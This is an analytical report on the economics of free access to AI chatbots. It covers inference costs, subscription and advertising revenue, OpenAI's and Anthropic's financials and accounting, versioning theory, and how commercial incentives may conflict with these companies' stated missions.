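# Paying for free access to frontier AI: revenue models, incentives and conflicts with the mission

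## How AI developers pay for free access, and what their missions promise

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that write text in reply to text. Each has a free tier, usually with limits on use, and most people stay on it. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Subscribers, business customers, advertisers and investors cover the cost of serving free users. OpenAI and Anthropic have declared in founding documents that they exist to benefit humanity, but the choices that bring in the most money may not be the ones that best serve that aim.

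### Why every answer costs something

A chatbot generates its answer when a user asks for it. The developer runs the trained model on specialised chips, a step called inference, and the model produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A web page, by contrast, is a stored file that a server can copy millions of times, so one more reader costs the publisher almost nothing.

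*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), an economic study of model prices, separates the cost of answering requests from the cost of training. Training is a sunk cost of between $1 million and $400 million per model. Each answer then uses processor time, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data) and electricity. Developers can spread the expense by processing many people's requests together, but only until they run out of chips. They also can't generate tokens in a quiet hour and store them for a busy one.

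Reuse makes the web cheap, but it helps much less with language models. A search system can compute a numerical summary of each document once and look it up for every later query. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), which compares the two methods, points out that a language model incurs the full cost of inference again with every query, and storing the repeated parts of a prompt recovers only some of it.

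Serving one person costs little. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost at a couple of cents or more per conversation (Reuters, 2023). *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) puts it at about 1.4 cents for a typical question to an AI search assistant. Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make answers cheaper. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that as the price of a token falls, people want more reasoning, and models use the extra tokens to check and refine their work before they reply.

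### Where the money comes from

OpenAI has tried nearly every way of funding free access. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, usage-based sales and advertising.

Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, but the developer's costs rise with use, so it makes money on light users and can lose it on heavy ones. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because "people use it much more than we expected" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*).

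Usage-based sales avoid that problem. A business connects its own software to the model through an API (application programming interface) and pays by the token, so the developer's income rises with its costs. Enterprise contracts often combine a fee per employee with an extra charge for heavy use.

Advertising is the only one of the four that earns money directly from free users. Advertisers pay for a place next to the answer to get those users' attention.

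Investors' capital is not revenue but money provided now in exchange for a share in a company that they expect to be worth more later. OpenAI announced $110 billion in investment in February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of Anthropic's application to sell shares to the public, puts the total that company has raised at about $141 billion. Capital on this scale lets a developer serve free users below cost for years, but the investors expect revenue eventually.

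A free tier depends partly on investors' patience and partly on a cross-subsidy, in which the developer uses the surplus from one group of customers to serve another below cost. Free access also serves a commercial purpose. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, describes a loop in which computing capacity makes better models possible, better models attract more users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more capacity (Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Free users are part of that loop because they may become subscribers and, since 2026, because they see ads.

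Anthropic relies on a narrower mix of revenue, from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company commits to keeping Claude free of ads. It still offers a free tier, for which it invests in its smaller models.

Google and Meta had very profitable advertising businesses long before they offered chatbots, Google's in search and video and Meta's in social networks. Those profits can fund a free assistant for a long time, so both companies have less need to make money from it quickly. They probably still face the incentives of advertising, since a good chatbot answer can replace a search that would have shown ads.

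### ChatGPT's plans and prices

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted to get feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). The company had no plan for paying for it. Altman later recalled a meeting that December at which he offered to consider any idea for covering the cost, because "we can't go on". The company tried two prices, $20 and $42, and chose $20 because people found $42 a little too high. It did no formal pricing study.

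OpenAI announced ChatGPT Plus on 1 February 2023. For $20 a month, subscribers got access at peak times, faster replies and new features first. In *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), OpenAI also promised to keep the free version and wrote that subscriptions would help "support free access availability to as many people as possible", meaning that paying subscribers would help subsidize free users. Former employees told Fortune (2023) that they had left over cultural and strategic shifts, including less emphasis on democratizing AI. Altman maintained that the company could balance democratization with making money.

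ChatGPT Pro, the $200 plan, followed in late 2024. OpenAI then added a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, which it launched in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, or about $4.40 by the conversion of the software developer Willison (2026). OpenAI extended Go to 170 more countries and then, on 16 January 2026, to everywhere ChatGPT was available, at $8 in the United States and at local prices in some other markets. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), Go gave people ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the free tier. The stronger reasoning models stayed mainly with Plus and Pro.

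OpenAI announced on the same January day that ads were coming. Altman had earlier called advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18, but he now defended it, citing the cost of infrastructure and people who would rather not pay. The ads began on 9 February 2026 for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users could turn the ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, ads were available in more than 40 countries.

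Also in August, OpenAI lifted the limit on text chats for free users, subject to guardrails against abuse. It gave them the GPT‑5.6 Luna model and reserved GPT‑5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers.

### What the missions promise

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those it affects. Article III of its *Certificate of Incorporation* requires it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". An earlier version, from 2021, referred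 instead to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

"Benefit humanity" is too broad to settle a decision about prices or release dates. It combines separate aims, two of which have their own sections in OpenAI's Charter. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using its influence over AGI for the good of all and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Under "Long-term safety", it commits to the research needed to make AGI safe. Because it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", it also pledges to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first.

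Neither founding text promises free access to a chatbot. People could benefit from AI without using it themselves, for example through better medicines. Reading broad benefit as broad access is an interpretation, which OpenAI's leaders have stated more and more explicitly. Friar told a panel in Davos that the mission is "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'*, 2026). By June 2026, one of the company's three main goals was to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit*, 2026). Anthropic makes the same interpretation less explicitly when it calls expanding access to Claude "central to our public benefit mission".

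OpenAI has dropped safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. The 2016 and 2017 text, reprinted by Fortune (2026), included helping the world build safe AI and distributing its benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. It also described the work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions and shows that the filing for 2024 replaced nearly all of the previous text with one sentence about benefiting all of humanity. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the word "safely" was gone and expects that it will now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety.

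A tax form is limited evidence of OpenAI's priorities, and the company still publishes commitments on safety. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists "resilience" against new risks, such as a model that makes it easier to create a pathogen, alongside "democratization" and "empowerment". Altman accepts that these aims can conflict and imagines periods when the company has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". However, his list omits the Charter's pledge to stop competing.

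### Three ways revenue and mission can conflict

A mission conflict occurs when the choice that earns a developer more works against an aim it has publicly stated. Such conflicts are hard to identify because a developer can defend almost any profitable choice as a way of funding the mission. Some of these defences are good, because a company that can't pay for its chips can't give anyone free access. A developer's choices are more telling when it could serve the stated aim better by accepting less money.

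Revenue conflicts with access when a developer earns more by giving some people a weaker model, a tighter limit or nothing at all. OpenAI's August 2026 change is a mild example, since only Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol. The loss to free users looks modest on one measure. In the company's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with a factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with an earlier model, and 68% less common with Sol (OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026)). Whether OpenAI could have afforded to give everyone Sol depends on its costs.

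Revenue can also conflict with the user's interest, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to put first. Anthropic wants Claude to act "unambiguously" for its users, and OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) commits the company to putting user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Anthropic gives the example of a person who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no ads to sell would go through the likely causes, such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and gains from this argument, but outsiders share the worry. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy over profit if its developer had trained it to generate advertising revenue. The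 question is hypothetical, and OpenAI's stated policy is that ads do not influence answers.

The conflict between revenue and safety is mostly about time. Suppose a developer has a finished model and a rival is about to release a similar one. Another month of testing might reveal a dangerous flaw, but the developer would lose a month of sales and perhaps some customers for good. Altman and Pachocki concede that the incentives around commercial and national competition "are hard to escape", and want an international body that could coordinate a slowdown when one is needed. Anthropic seems to face the same pressure. Mowshowitz takes its filing to mean that it will slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* records the founders' reply that Anthropic can lead on safety only if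 it also leads in technical development and commercialization. They may well be right, but a company with commercial reasons to keep going would also want to believe this.

Sometimes the money and the mission do point the same way, and the lifting of the limit on free text chats is probably such a case. Before there were ads, every extra message from a free user was a cost with no income attached. Now a message can carry an ad, so OpenAI may earn more by letting people keep talking, and people who can't pay get more use of the model. (OpenAI itself explained the change by its mission and did not mention ads.)

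Anthropic objects to these same ads on the user's behalf, so a choice that eases one conflict can worsen another. Anthropic calls its refusal of ads "a choice with tradeoffs", and giving up that income leaves it less to spend on people who don't pay. Altman criticized Anthropic on this point in February 2026, after it mocked chatbot ads in its Super Bowl commercials. AIChief reported that he called the company dishonest, accused it of selling an expensive product to "rich people", and said that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the entire United States used Claude.

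## What free users cost and what they bring in

How hard it is to fund a free tier depends on how many people subscribe, how much it costs to serve subscribers and free users, and how much advertisers will pay to reach the free users. OpenAI publishes some of these figures, others come from leaked financial accounts and press reports, and outsiders have to estimate the rest.

### The break-even condition

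A developer with a free tier covers its costs for a year when

N(p − c) + F(a − f) + I ≥ K

- N is the number of paying customers, p is what the average one pays in a year, and c is what it costs to serve that customer, which is mostly inference.
- F is the number of free users, a is the year's advertising revenue from the average one, and f is the cost of serving that person.
- K is the year's fixed costs, such as research, training new models and most salaries, which don't rise when one more person asks a question.
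- I is the money that investors provide, including any left over from earlier years.

N(p − c) is the surplus from paying customers, and F(a − f) is the gain or loss on free users. Anthropic sells no ads, so its a is zero and every free user adds f to its costs. A developer that does sell ads saves money by limiting free use if the ads bring in less than that use costs, unless free users benefit it in some other way. If ads bring in more, it earns money by getting free users to come more often and stay longer.

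The formula simplifies some things. For instance, ChatGPT Go subscribers both pay and see ads, and a large company buying through the API has little in common with a person on a $20 plan.

### OpenAI's free users in 2025

OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to the audited accounts that the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). It spent $19.18 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on the direct cost of providing the service (the "cost of revenue"), $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion on administration.

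These figures don't separate free users from paying ones. The best available estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) starts from The Information's reporting that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including around $4.5 billion on paying users. That leaves about $4 billion for free users, or 40 to 50% of the total.

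ChatGPT had no ads in 2025, so a was zero. With $8.5 billion as the total for inference, the condition works out as follows:

- N(p − c) = 13.1 − 4.5 = $8.6 billion
- F(a − f) = 0 − 4.0 = −$4.0 billion
- K = 34.0 − 8.5 = $25.5 billion
- I = 25.5 − 8.6 + 4.0 = $20.9 billion

The last line must equal the operating loss in the accounts, because K is everything OpenAI spent on things other than inference. Investors didn't have to cover all of the loss in cash, since OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares. Sevilla and colleagues put that share-based pay at $6 billion for the year.

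Serving free users therefore used up nearly half of the surplus from paying customers. But OpenAI would still have lost about $17 billion if it had served no free users and kept all its paying ones. The company depends on investors much more because of research than because of free access.

Those research costs also recur. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that from August to December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the company took in $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on inference, for a gross profit of about $2 billion. It had spent around $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch. Some of that work will also benefit later models, so GPT-5 may have been a better investment than this comparison suggests. But competitors caught up within months, and OpenAI had to pay for the next model. It has not yet paid off K, so it has no surplus to give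 away.

### How far advertising covers the cost

By December 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, including 100 million subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. That leaves 1.1 billion free users, up from about 850 million in February.

OpenAI has not said what its free users cost in 2026, but the 2025 estimate allows a rough projection. Spreading $4 billion over 850 million free users gives $4.71 per person per year. That is at least plausible, since it would pay for six or seven questions a week at the 1.4 cents per question that one study gives for AI search. If the cost per person has stayed the same, 1.1 billion free users cost about $5.2 billion a year.

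Advertising revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI put the annualized run rate at $1 billion on 31 August 2026, less than 200 days after the first ads. Friar later said it was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). On these inputs, advertising covers 39% of the cost of free users at the pre-holiday rate and 58% at the Cyber Monday rate.

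The result is sensitive to the assumptions, and the cost per free user is the least certain of them:

| Assumption | Yearly cost of free users | Share covered at $2 billion | Share covered at $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.71 per free user, as above | $5.2 billion | 39% | 58% |
| Total cost unchanged since 2025 | $4.0 billion | 50% | 75% |
| Only 700 million free users on average in 2025, so $5.71 each | $6.3 billion | 32% | 48% |
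| Cost per free user has halved | $2.6 billion | 77% | 116% |
| Cost per free user has doubled | $10.4 billion | 19% | 29% |

It's unclear whether the cost per person has risen or fallen. Sevilla and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models many times cheaper to run each year, but OpenAI lifted its limit on free text chats in August, and newer models tend to use more tokens per answer. If each new free user costs as much and sees as many ads as the existing ones, growth makes the shortfall larger in dollars but leaves it the same in percentage terms.

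The $3 billion run rate can also mislead, because it scales an unusually good shopping period up to a full year. EconoTimes notes that nobody can yet tell whether the pace will last. OpenAI will have earned much less than $3 billion from ads in 2026, roughly $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion if the business grew steadily between the dates for which there are figures. Free users, who averaged somewhere near a billion, will have cost about $4.6 billion. On that basis, ads will have paid for less than a fifth of free use in their first year.

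Paying customers and investors have to cover the rest. In February there were 17 free users for every subscriber, so if subscribers alone had paid for free use, each would have had to pay $80 a year. That is a third of the price of ChatGPT Plus, and more than a Go subscriber in India pays a year. By December there were 11 free users per subscriber, and ads covered part of the cost of free use. The amount needed from each subscriber had fallen to $32 at the pre-holiday rate, or $22 at the Cyber Monday rate.

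OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026). The loss on free users, at roughly $3.7 billion for 2026, would be about 8% of that year's total.

These sums probably understate what free users cost when chips are scarce. If a paying customer is waiting for the same computing time, a free answer costs OpenAI the revenue it could have earned from that customer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seemed to have this in mind when he wrote in a memo to staff on 3 December 2026 that greater efficiency would let the company "put compute to revenue-generating purposes" (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*).

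Advertising revenue could still grow a great deal. In January 2026, as OpenAI announced its ads, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that ads could add between $2 billion and $15 billion a year without any growth in users. The break-even point of about $5.2 billion is well within that range. Near the top of the range, the free tier would make a large profit that could help pay for research.

### How accounting can hide the subsidy

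A company's figures can be accurate and still obscure the cost of free users. OpenAI's internal "compute margin" is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. It reached 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024 (Bergen (2025), in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*, again relaying The Information). The figure helps in judging whether OpenAI charges its customers enough, but it leaves out free users.

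OpenAI's margin for 2025 depends on which costs it subtracts from revenue, although its loss is the same in every case. Subtracting only the $4.5 billion of inference for paying users gives a margin of 66%, while subtracting all $8.5 billion of inference gives 35%. The audited cost of revenue, $7.5 billion, gives 43%.

That $7.5 billion is also less than the estimated total for inference, so if the estimates are right, some inference costs must appear elsewhere in the accounts. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI records the cost of free use as marketing. They noticed that The Information first reported marketing costs of $300 million for 2024, but later wrote that the $2 billion for the first half of 2025 was nearly double the 2024 total, which implies a total of over $1 billion. Both reports could be true if the later figures included inference for free users. In the audited accounts,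 sales and marketing costs also rose fivefold between 2024 and 2025, while revenue rose about three and a half times.

However, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing, fit this explanation poorly. Of the $17.2 billion that Microsoft charged in 2025, OpenAI recorded $6.05 billion as cost of revenue and only $527 million as sales and marketing, according to Zitron. If OpenAI did book $4 billion of free use as marketing, it must have run most of it on other suppliers' machines. But the $6.05 billion doesn't show that OpenAI booked free use as cost of revenue, because it may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Sevilla and colleagues put that share at about 20%, which would be $2.6 billion. OpenAI may well split free use between the two categories.

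In its filing to go public, Anthropic uses a different measure, which it calls compute efficiency: revenue divided by the cost of computing and infrastructure. The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, on $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because the company had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity (Sacra, *Anthropic*). This measure is stricter than OpenAI's compute margin because it includes computing unrelated to paying customers. But it combines training, research and inference, so it doesn't show what Anthropic's free users cost. Sacra also warns against reading it as a gross margin.

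Comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's marketing costs wouldn't help much in working out what free users cost, because a high figure could reflect commissions at Anthropic and free chats at OpenAI. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as sales and marketing, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. When a customer buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller and leaves Microsoft's part out of its revenue. Accounting rules allow both methods.

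Net losses are an even worse guide. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar instruments, which used no cash. Its operating loss was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025 also includes a large accounting charge related to its change to a for-profit structure.

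Anthropic therefore seems able to pay for its free tier out of current revenue. Customers who pay by usage, mostly businesses and developers, provided 79% of that revenue, and subscribers provided the other 21%. OpenAI has many more free users and still needs money from investors.

### Subscribers who cost more than they pay

Some of the cross-subsidy goes to paying subscribers. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis bought subscriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks on them until it hit the weekly limits. A fully used $200 ChatGPT plan provided as much as $14,000 worth of tokens a month at API prices, and a $200 Claude plan about $8,000 (TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*).

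The title of that article overstates the loss, because API prices include the developer's profit. SemiAnalysis also estimated that a subscriber on the top plans can use 5.7% of the allowance before OpenAI loses money, and about 10% before Anthropic does. At API prices, 5.7% of OpenAI's $14,000 allowance and 10% of Anthropic's $8,000 allowance both come to about $800. If those tokens cost the developer $200, the price of the subscription, then its costs are about a quarter of the API price. A subscriber who used the whole allowance would therefore cost OpenAI about $3,500 a month, or Anthropic about $2,000.

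After the $200 fee, OpenAI would still lose $3,300 a month on one such subscriber, about what it spends each month on 8,000 free users. Few people come close to their limits, but the cheaper plans can lose money well below them. OpenAI loses money on a Plus subscriber who uses more than 11.4% of the allowance, while Anthropic breaks even on Claude Pro at around 20%.

So light subscribers support heavy subscribers as well as free users. OpenAI defended its first subscription as a way to support free access. On average that is probably right, but some of the money goes to professionals who run coding agents all day, which is hard to describe as broad access. Competition is a better explanation for subsidizing these professionals, since AI developers want them as customers and, according to TechSpot, tighter limits or higher prices could slow the developers' growth.

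### What free users give back

A free user is worth more to a developer than the advertising revenue they bring in. Some free users subscribe later, many form a habit that makes them less likely to try a rival, and their conversations can help to train new models. A large audience also impresses investors. When these returns are included, the condition for making money on a free user becomes a + v ≥ f, where v is the present value of everything the person is likely to bring in apart from ad revenue.

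Later subscriptions are the easiest part of v to estimate. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year and an American Go subscriber $96. Free users cost $4.71 each and bring in $1.82 from ads at the pre-holiday rate, a gap of $2.89. If the average new subscriber leaves OpenAI $100 after inference costs, OpenAI would need 2.9% of free users to become subscribers each year because of the free tier to close the gap. Without ads, it would need 4.7%.

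Actual growth was faster than that. OpenAI gained about 50 million subscribers between February and December 2026, equal to 6% of the free users it had at the start. If half of them subscribed because of the free tier, it roughly paid for itself at the pre-holiday advertising rate.

There are good reasons to doubt that it did. Some of the new subscribers would have paid for ChatGPT even without a free version, and some current free users would otherwise pay. Many of the newcomers may have chosen Go, and outside rich countries a Go subscriber may leave the company much less than $100. Others will cancel within a few months. A fair test would be to withdraw the free tier from randomly chosen regions and count the subscriptions, but a company that cares about growth is unlikely to try it.

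The value of habit is even harder to estimate. Sevilla and colleagues observe that it's difficult to profit from a new GPT model if Claude and Gemini keep drawing users away. OpenAI's free tier keeps people from switching to a competitor's, so part of its value is the losses it prevents. That benefit would shrink if every developer cut back its free tier at once, but no company can safely cut back first.

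### Telling mission from customer acquisition

If a free tier might pay for itself, its existence is weak evidence of why a developer offers it. *How Nonprofits Grow* (1983), by the economist Estelle James, offers a way to think about such motives. It describes a nonprofit whose managers value some of its activities for their own sake, are indifferent to others, and dislike a few. Because they also have to break even, they run some activities at a profit and spend the surplus on the ones they value. A university, for example, can use the income from large undergraduate classes to pay for research and doctoral training.

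The model predicts that an organisation will expand an activity it doesn't care about only until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. It will expand an activity it values beyond that point and accept a loss, until the loss outweighs the good it thinks the activity does. It will stop expanding a profitable activity it dislikes before that point, giving up some of the money.

For chatbots, this means that a developer interested only in gaining customers adds free users, and improves what they get, until a + v equals f for the last user added. A developer with a mission of broad access goes further and knowingly serves people who will never repay the cost. The two can be distinguished by how they treat the people from whom they have least to gain, but not by their total losses on the free tier, because a customer-seeking company may also lose money for years while it waits for subscriptions.

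Such people might live where advertisers pay little and few can afford a subscription. If a developer gives them the same model and the same limits as free users in the United States, it is probably spending money on its mission. If it sets each country's limits by the revenue it expects there, customer acquisition is enough to explain the free access. The developer's response once nearly everyone in a market who might subscribe has done so would be another sign. At that stage v is small, and a company that offered free access only to recruit subscribers would cut it back.

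OpenAI's decision to lift the limit on free text chats doesn't show which kind of developer the company is, because ads had raised *a* and either kind would then have allowed more free use.

Altman called ads a last resort, which in James's model makes them a profitable activity that OpenAI disliked. The company should then sell fewer ads than it could, and it might stop expanding them once they had paid for the free tier. Selling more than that wouldn't prove that OpenAI had stopped caring about its mission, because it could spend the extra money on safety research or medicines. One would have to see where the surplus went. James's nonprofits have no owners to claim it, while OpenAI and Anthropic both have shareholders who expect a return.

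OpenAI's instructions to its staff are probably the best evidence for now, and they favour customer acquisition. Brockman's memo of December 2026 made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main measure as it prepares to sell shares to the public (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). This measure gives future revenue less weight the longer the company has to wait for it. Brockman told employees to consider the effect on revenue before going ahead with any project. He described weekly users as a proxy still one step away from revenue, as 凤凰网 reports, and said that most projects should look only about six months ahead.

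In the memo, Brockman asked staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission", according to Faisal, and a person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that OpenAI still wants more weekly users. But the measure gives more weight to free users who will soon see ads or subscribe. At an illustrative discount rate of 20% a year, $100 from someone who subscribes next year is worth $83 today, while $100 from a student who can't afford to subscribe for another ten years is worth $16.

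## How free and paid versions are made different

A developer that wants some of its free users to subscribe has to keep something back for subscribers. The free version has to be good enough that people don't leave for a rival, but not so good that few of them will pay for more. Economists call this versioning, which means selling different versions of a product so that customers sort themselves by what they are willing to pay. The seller doesn't have to know which customers are students and which are lawyers, as long as the lawyers choose the expensive version.

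### A seller with two customers

Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen set out the standard theory in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). The seller in their model has no competitors, can't tell its customers apart, and offers everyone the same menu of qualities and prices.

Suppose a student would pay $20 a month for each unit of quality and a lawyer would pay $30. A version of quality q costs the seller 5q² dollars per customer, so the first unit costs $5, the second $15, the third $25 and the fourth $35. The student should then get quality 2 and the lawyer quality 3, because any further unit would cost more than it is worth to them.

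If the seller offers those two versions, it can charge the student the full $40. It can charge the lawyer at most $70, not the full $90, because the lawyer values the student's version at $60 and could come out $20 ahead by buying it for $40. If the seller cuts the student's version to quality 1 and charges $20, the lawyer would gain only $10 by choosing it, so the seller can raise the price of the top version to $80.

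| Student's version | Student pays | Lawyer pays | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 2 | $40 | $70 | $65 | $45 |
| Quality 1 | $20 | $80 | $50 | $50 |

The second unit was worth $20 to the student and cost only $15, but the seller earns $5 more by withholding it.

Making quality cheaper doesn't remove this incentive. If quality q costs kq²/2, the seller raises the student's quality until kq = 20 − (30 − 20) = 10, while the best level for everyone together is kq = 20. The student therefore gets half the best quality, 10/k instead of 20/k, however small k becomes.

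The pressure is stronger if the lower version is free. Each unit of quality in it then takes $30 off what the lawyer will pay and brings in nothing from the student, so this seller would do best to offer no free version at all. Real developers, however, can earn money from free users through ads and later subscriptions, and they have many free users. ChatGPT has 11 for every subscriber. At that ratio, an extra unit of quality in the free version pays for itself if it brings in $2.73 more from each free user, on top of the cost of providing it.

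Competition also protects free users, because a lawyer who finds one free chatbot poor can try another before paying. TNW's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* interprets the August 2026 change as an attempt to keep people from leaving for Claude, Gemini and other free alternatives.

### How much of the gap is cost

An extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, so a seller that removes features from the cheap edition is clearly versioning, or making that edition worse so that more people buy the expensive one. Better chatbot models cost more to run, so a gap between tiers can also reflect cost. In the example, the student gets quality 1 and the lawyer gets 3, but a seller that cared only about its customers would still have left a smaller gap, giving them 2 and 3. A gap is therefore weak evidence that a seller is holding back quality unless we know how much it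 would cost to close.

OpenAI's prices give a rough idea. Its GPT-6 family has a small model (Luna), a larger one (Sol) and the largest (Astra). For a million tokens of input and a million of output, OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for Luna, $2 and $10 for Sol, and $10 and $50 for Astra. Suppose that each of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users asks one question a day, with 5,000 tokens of input (including the earlier conversation) and 500 of output:

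| Model | Price per question | Per user per year | All free users per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00075 | $0.27 | $0.3 billion |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.015 | $5.48 | $6 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.075 | $27.38 | $30 billion |

These figures are prices, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. They also leave out images, voice and long reasoning, which the 2025 estimate of $4.71 per free user included. Even so, answering every question with Sol would cost far more than using Luna, and giving everyone Astra looks unaffordable for a company whose ads bring in $2 billion to $3 billion a year at recent rates.

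Giving free users a little access to Sol would cost much less than giving it to them all the time. Letting each of them ask Sol instead of Luna one question a week would add about $0.8 billion a year at these prices, or several times that if people saved the question for hard problems. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. Cost explains why free users don't have Sol all the time, but it doesn't explain as well why they never have it in ordinary chat.

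### ChatGPT's tiers in October 2026

| Plan | Monthly price in the US | Chat model | Extra reasoning | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Luna | One "Think" button | Yes |
| Go | $8 | Luna | One "Think" button | Yes |
| Plus | $20 | Sol | Medium and High | No |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Sol, plus Astra within limits | Medium to Extra High, and Pro | No |

Ordinary text chats are unlimited on Free and Go, but file uploads, image generation, voice and data analysis have separate limits. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, the $8 Go plan raises most of those limits and gives the model a longer memory of the conversation, but its voice limits are the same as on the free plan. When Go launched, its main attraction was ten times as many messages as Free. Now that free users have unlimited text, Go subscribers pay for more images, files and memory, and they still see ads.

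Plus subscribers can use Astra only in Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office tasks and programming, as Notebookcheck reported in *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. They need a Pro plan to use it in ordinary chat. The $500 version of Pro also has a faster mode, "Ultrafast", which uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

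### Where Anthropic and Google drew the line

In late 2025, Anthropic gave free users its mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the larger Opus models for subscribers, who paid $20, $100 or $200 a month. The number of messages a free user could send depended on demand. Neither the free plan nor the paid plans had ads.

Google gave free users limited access to its best general model. In September 2025 they could send Gemini 2.5 Pro five prompts a day, compared with 100 on the $20 plan and 500 on the $250 plan. The free version could also handle only about 32,000 tokens of text at once, compared with a million for subscribers. Both companies have since replaced these models, but the two designs suit different people. Someone with one short, hard question a day loses little with a few free prompts to the best model, while someone who chats all evening is better off with unlimited use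 of a smaller one.

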